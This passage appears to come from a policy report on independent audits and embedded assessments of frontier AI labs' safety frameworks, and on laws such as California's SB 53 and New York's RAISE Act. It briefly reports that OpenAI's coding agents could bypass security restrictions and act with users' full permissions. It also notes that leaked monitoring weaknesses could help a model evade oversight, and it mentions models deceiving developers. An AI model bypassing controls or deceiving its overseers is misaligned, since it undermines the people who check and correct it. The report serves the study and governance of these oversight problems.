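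At OpenAI, the clearest potential conflict of interest involves Goodfire. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward to assess a possible buyer neutrally. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which can still make models safer but doesn't count as an audit.

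Each Transluce researcher also needs OpenAI's approval to enter its offices. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people handling valuable secrets, but it could also use this power to keep out its toughest critics. Publishing the number of rejected candidates and the general reasons for rejecting them would make such misuse easier to detect.

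Employees may also be less willing to speak openly to assessors because OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during outside safety work. The firings could discourage other employees whether or not OpenAI was right.

SaferAI found that none of the twelve frameworks it scored contained a promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Anthropic's current policy comes close, because it lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. SaferAI scored an older version, so its score of zero for Anthropic is probably out of date. OpenAI's assurances to Apollo are in an agreement about one pilot, so the next assessor might not get them.

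### The case for restricting access

Developers can reasonably reply that few organisations know how to do external reviews. Anthropic calls its external reviews an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for them. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that embedded assessments have no standards yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen over time.

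Reviewers are scarce, which is a better reason to start with small review arrangements than to keep them small. The shortage also makes it more important to be open about the terms, because other companies are likely to copy the first arrangements. Developers should not waste reviewers' limited time by making them negotiate over each document.

Giving evaluators more access could also create security risks. CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Someone who can read a company's code and training methods could do it great damage, and a leaked weakness in its monitoring could help a model or an attacker evade it.

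This justifies vetting, secure devices, supervised work and delays before publication. It may also justify keeping reviewers out of most internal messages, which contain a lot that is unrelated to safety. It doesn't explain why an assessor may speak only to approved employees, since a vetted reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could interview anyone on the relevant teams with similar protection. It also doesn't explain why reviewers in the summer couldn't disclose redactions, because saying that a passage is missing doesn't reveal its contents.

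GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedding reviewers in a company can improve security. A reviewer who works on the company's premises can see more than an outsider, while the company keeps stronger control of the information. The summer's trial supports this, since METR and Redwood found weaknesses using devices that never left OpenAI's offices.

### How much assurance a review provides

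Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they make some checks and report that they found no sign of a serious error. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects. AI companies and journalists often use "independent assessment" for anything in this range, so it helps to ask what conclusion each kind of access could support.

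| What reviewers can see | Example | The most a good review could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | SaferAI's scores | The framework contains a given commitment |
| A nearly complete risk report | Anthropic's external reviews | The conclusions follow from the evidence in the report |
| Selected systems and staff for a few weeks or months | OpenAI's pilots | The tests or training run examined have certain strengths and faults |
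| Systems, staff and records on a continuing basis | GovAI's proposal | The developer's daily practice matches what it claims |

GovAI recommends that assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that evaluators have a clear way to escalate concerns. It also recommends that the assessments cover at least the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the alignment of the models.

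OpenAI's pilots cover alignment best. A broader assessment of its monitors still depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on the scope. None of the four projects focuses on security controls and permissions, which is a significant omission because METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's coding agents could bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

In October, METR proposed giving evaluators more access than the pilots did. Ideally, evaluators could use a company's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same questions would. With continuing access of this kind, METR could have returned in September to check whether OpenAI's fixes worked, instead of relying on the company's statement.

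Deeper access costs more and can make reviewers less independent. Reviewers who spend years working beside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions or feel reluctant to criticise them. Companies could limit this by rotating reviewers, as many countries require for the auditors of listed companies, though each new team would need time to learn the systems.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might cite a narrow review as proof that its whole safety programme works. Reviewers can make this harder by stating at the top of a report which of the four jobs they did, what they asked to see but didn't get, and which claims they didn't test. Even a reviewer with full access can't check a decision or test that left no record.

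## How evidence and changes are recorded, and what the law requires

Outsiders can check a developer's old claim only if someone recorded what the developer claimed and knew at the time. A useful entry gives the claim, its date, the version of the framework in force, the evidence, who checked it, and what result would overturn it. It also has space to add what happened later. Whoever keeps the record should correct mistakes with a dated note and leave the original in place.

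The entry below covers Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research |
| Date and rule | 10 February 2026, under version 2.2 of the policy |
| Evidence | Anthropic's own assessments, which it called "more subjective than we would like" |
| Who checked it | Anthropic; the announcement names no outside reviewer |
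| What would overturn it | Anthropic didn't say. One candidate: the model does a new remote researcher's whole job for three months |
| What happened later | Anthropic published a sabotage risk report the same day, and dropped the threshold on 24 February |

The last row explains why Anthropic will probably never revisit the decision, which a reader of the current policy alone wouldn't learn.

### Writing predictions down first

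People have to propose a test like the one in the fifth row before they run it. Once they know the result, they tend to believe they expected it, and they can usually interpret a vague threshold to fit it.

Researchers can also choose which result to report. If a model gives novices no help and researchers measure five independent outcomes at the 5 percent significance level, they have a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). A developer that wants a reassuring result can report only the test that its model failed.

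When the outcome is uncertain, the prediction should be a probability. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, grades such predictions:

*Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. Forecasters average their scores over many questions.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. A forecaster who gave a 70 percent chance on 7 August that OpenAI would confirm the rating by the end of September would score (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. One who said 20 percent would score 0.64.

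Forecasters also get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70 percent chance, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70 percent and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100 percent, where lower is better.

One good score could be luck, and the method is nearly useless for forecasts of catastrophes. In a year without one, forecasts of 0.1 percent and 1 percent both score 0.0001 or less, although the second implies ten times the danger. Forecasters can show skill only on events that happen more often, such as an outside team breaking a filter. They also need outcomes that the developer doesn't control. The question about Astra, for example, was strictly about what OpenAI would announce, which isn't quite the same as what the model could do.

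### The records that exist

Anthropic keeps one of the fuller public records. By late May 2026, its policy page linked to every version, with redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It had no redlines for 2.1, or for 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. Anyone can make the missing redlines from the published texts, so the lack of evidence behind the changes is a bigger gap.

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic also recorded how it responded to the four shortfalls it had found in its own compliance.

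| Shortfall | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Evaluations finished three days late | Extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six |
| Staff replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy | Rewrote the ambiguous clause and promised to clarify such clauses earlier |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | Began tracking these gaps systematically |
| Tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer | Changed the policy to acknowledge the problem |

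In three of the four cases, Anthropic mainly changed the rule. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. The longer interval may well produce better tests. But if a company responds to breaches by loosening its rules, it will report fewer breaches whether or not its models become safer.

As of late May 2026, the page listed no second review of this kind. In March 2026, Anthropic posted a policy that gives its staff more ways to report possible breaches, including a route for informal questions.

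Anthropic also reports progress on the safety roadmap it introduced with version 3.0. On 2 April 2026, less than six weeks later, it announced that it had met two goals by launching its planned "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can't read the report, and launching a project is a weak goal because a project can start on time and produce nothing. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects under way, which should tell readers more. It could make the roadmap much more informative by publishing the probability it gives each goal of being met on time, then scoring those forecasts against the results.

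METR's comparison of twelve frameworks sets quotations from the companies side by side under nine headings. It shows, for example, that eleven companies wrote about protecting model weights and nine about when they would run evaluations. The comparison covers only what the companies wrote, and it goes out of date. The December 2025 edition uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and both companies have since replaced them. The edition's summary also refers to "all three policies" at one point, apparently left over from the 2024 original.

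Trackers of company commitments try to record conduct as well, but they too can go out of date. Zach Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch before Anthropic's rewrite and the Hugging Face incident. A tracker that depends on one person can stop being updated at any time, and readers may mistake an old entry for a current one.

### Grok 4: a promise checked against conduct

xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August 2025, about six weeks after it had launched the model without one, despite the promise in its draft framework to share evaluation results. By then people had been using the model for weeks without the results that would have helped them judge its risks.

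A fair entry would also include xAI's possible defence. The framework was still a draft, and it covered only models not yet in development in February. If work on Grok 4 had already begun by then, xAI did not strictly break a promise. This would be a poor excuse for withholding safety results from the public, but it affects whether the entry should read "broken" or "not covered".

Outsiders could check this promise because the launch and the missing card were both public. They can't check whether a company has kept a promise to review incidents or test a safeguard internally. Public trackers will therefore record far more broken promises about publishing than about anything else, even if companies break other promises just as often.

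### What each law tests

A law can test whether a framework exists, whether the developer follows it, and whether it is good enough to control the risk.

| Law or code | Does a framework exist? | Does the developer follow it? | Is it adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | A legal duty, but with no routine check | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, by self-assessment | Yes, by self-assessment |
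| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | A legal duty, but with no audit | No |
| Illinois' SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Yes | Yes, by independent audit | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in 2026 | No | Only if the developer chooses an audit | No |

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security, outside assessment and risks from internal use. The developer decides what that approach is. For instance, it must describe its approach to using third parties, but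 the act doesn't require it to use any.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act doesn't define "material modification". xAI's removal of both its numerical limits in June 2026 would very likely count as one. The act also doesn't require evidence for the justification, so Anthropic's brief reason for changing its threshold for novel weapons, that the new wording better tracks the threat, might be enough.

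SB 53 also has rules that help preserve evidence. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If it redacts a document, it must explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. It must also summarise its risk assessments by the time it launches a new model, so a covered company that repeated the Grok 4 launch today would break the law. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

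Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It sets stricter requirements for revisions than SB 53 does. At least every twelve months, signatories must assess whether their framework is still adequate and whether they are following it, and give the reasons for any breach. They must do this sooner if they have reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that they aren't following it. Each update needs a version number, a date, and a change log that explains how and why the framework changed. The assessment covers the right questions, but each signatory does it itself and has an interest in the result.

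METR quotes another part of the code, which requires risk tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Google DeepMind's "historical rates" would be hard to defend as measurable without a stated baseline. Astra reached Critical, the top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, so on a plain reading OpenAI needs a further tier for that risk. It could define that tier in its separate framework for complying with EU law.

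**New York's RAISE Act.** The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53, including the 30-day rule. Unlike SB 53, it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which could give officials better grounds to object to a vague framework. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

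A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive these reports. Developers usually have to submit summaries of internal risks every three months, and the office must agree to any other schedule, whereas a developer in California can set a reasonable alternative itself. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

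Illinois' SB 315 adds an audit requirement that the other two states lack. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also mentions rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. The bill passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0.

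The audits will check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). They therefore have the usual limits of a procedural check. Akerman, a law firm, compares the law to federal securities law, under which companies disclose information and others judge it. The comparison is apt, though the public will usually find a biology evaluation harder to understand than investors find a balance sheet.

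Two California acts that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors. Under AB 1405, auditors must register with the state from January 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that they may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous twelve months.

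SB 813 creates a voluntary, state-approved class of auditors called independent verification organizations. The criteria for approval are due by 1 May 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under this act is relevant to liability but doesn't settle it, so companies have some reason to pay for one.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't be expected to "grade its own homework". But neither act requires a developer to hire an auditor, so a company can still rely on its own assessment. Bauer-Kahan also acknowledged in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators who sign contracts with the companies they evaluate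 can have a conflict of interest. AB 1405 bars auditors with interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, though hardly anyone could do the work if an ordinary fee counted as such an interest.

### SB 53 after a year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 mainly as a way of producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify what they say. The report calls the act a critical first step, but treats some basic choices as still open a year after it passed, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. After finishing their work on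 the report, three of its authors and advisers moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

Critics doubt that the act does much to verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the act with ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment, because the act provides "disclosure of intent" where the principles call for verified compliance. The act's text mostly supports the critics, since the state receives reports and can sue but the act sets up no routine inspection of a developer's records.

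The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in incident reporting. Under the act, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A break-in that ends with stolen source code may not qualify. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Newsom asked experts in September to consider adding such incidents to the definition. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also wants the act to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, a protection the company lacked in July.

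From January 2027, California must publish yearly reports containing anonymised totals for incidents and whistleblowers' reports. The act doesn't require any count of how often developers broke their frameworks, so official figures won't be enough to determine how well companies have complied.

The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards for every AI company, require independent testing from training to deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. Such standards would give California a test of adequacy, which all three states' laws now lack. The recommendations are still proposals, and Moses notes that a California bill usually takes effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators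 vote to speed it up.

### Do penalties reward vague promises?

When developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, those that promise the most face the greatest risk. In California, a developer that commits to testing every model's hacking ability before release risks a fine of up to $1 million if it skips one test. If its framework says only that it "may" run the test, it can skip it without breaking the framework. Lawyers who review a framework before publication will notice that the weaker wording carries less risk.

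There is some evidence for this objection, but it is weak. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and xAI removed its numerical limits four months after that. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and xAI had already replaced "would" with "may" in August 2025, before Newsom signed the act. SaferAI's researchers found vague wording throughout frameworks that companies wrote before any such penalty applied. Even for the smallest company the main duties cover, the maximum fine is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the bad publicity of a lawsuit probably matters more.

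Researchers could test the objection by counting firm and optional promises in each framework before and after January 2026. If the law led companies to soften their wording, those above the $500 million threshold should have done so more than those below it. With only about a dozen frameworks to compare, researchers would detect only a large difference.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That pace is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute, but lawmakers don't have to accept commitments that say only "may". They could let developers choose their own thresholds while requiring them to name the test for each one and the result that would count as crossing it. Auditors in Illinois could help by listing every clause that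 is too vague to audit, since a company that promised almost nothing could otherwise pass with a perfect record.

The penalties could also discourage companies from admitting mistakes. Anthropic risked little more than embarrassment when it published its four shortfalls in 2024. A late evaluation could now count as a failure to comply with its framework. The company is not allowed to lie about it, but has a stronger reason to say nothing. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by exempting minor breaches that a developer finds, fixes and discloses promptly, and reserving fines for breaches that are serious or hidden.
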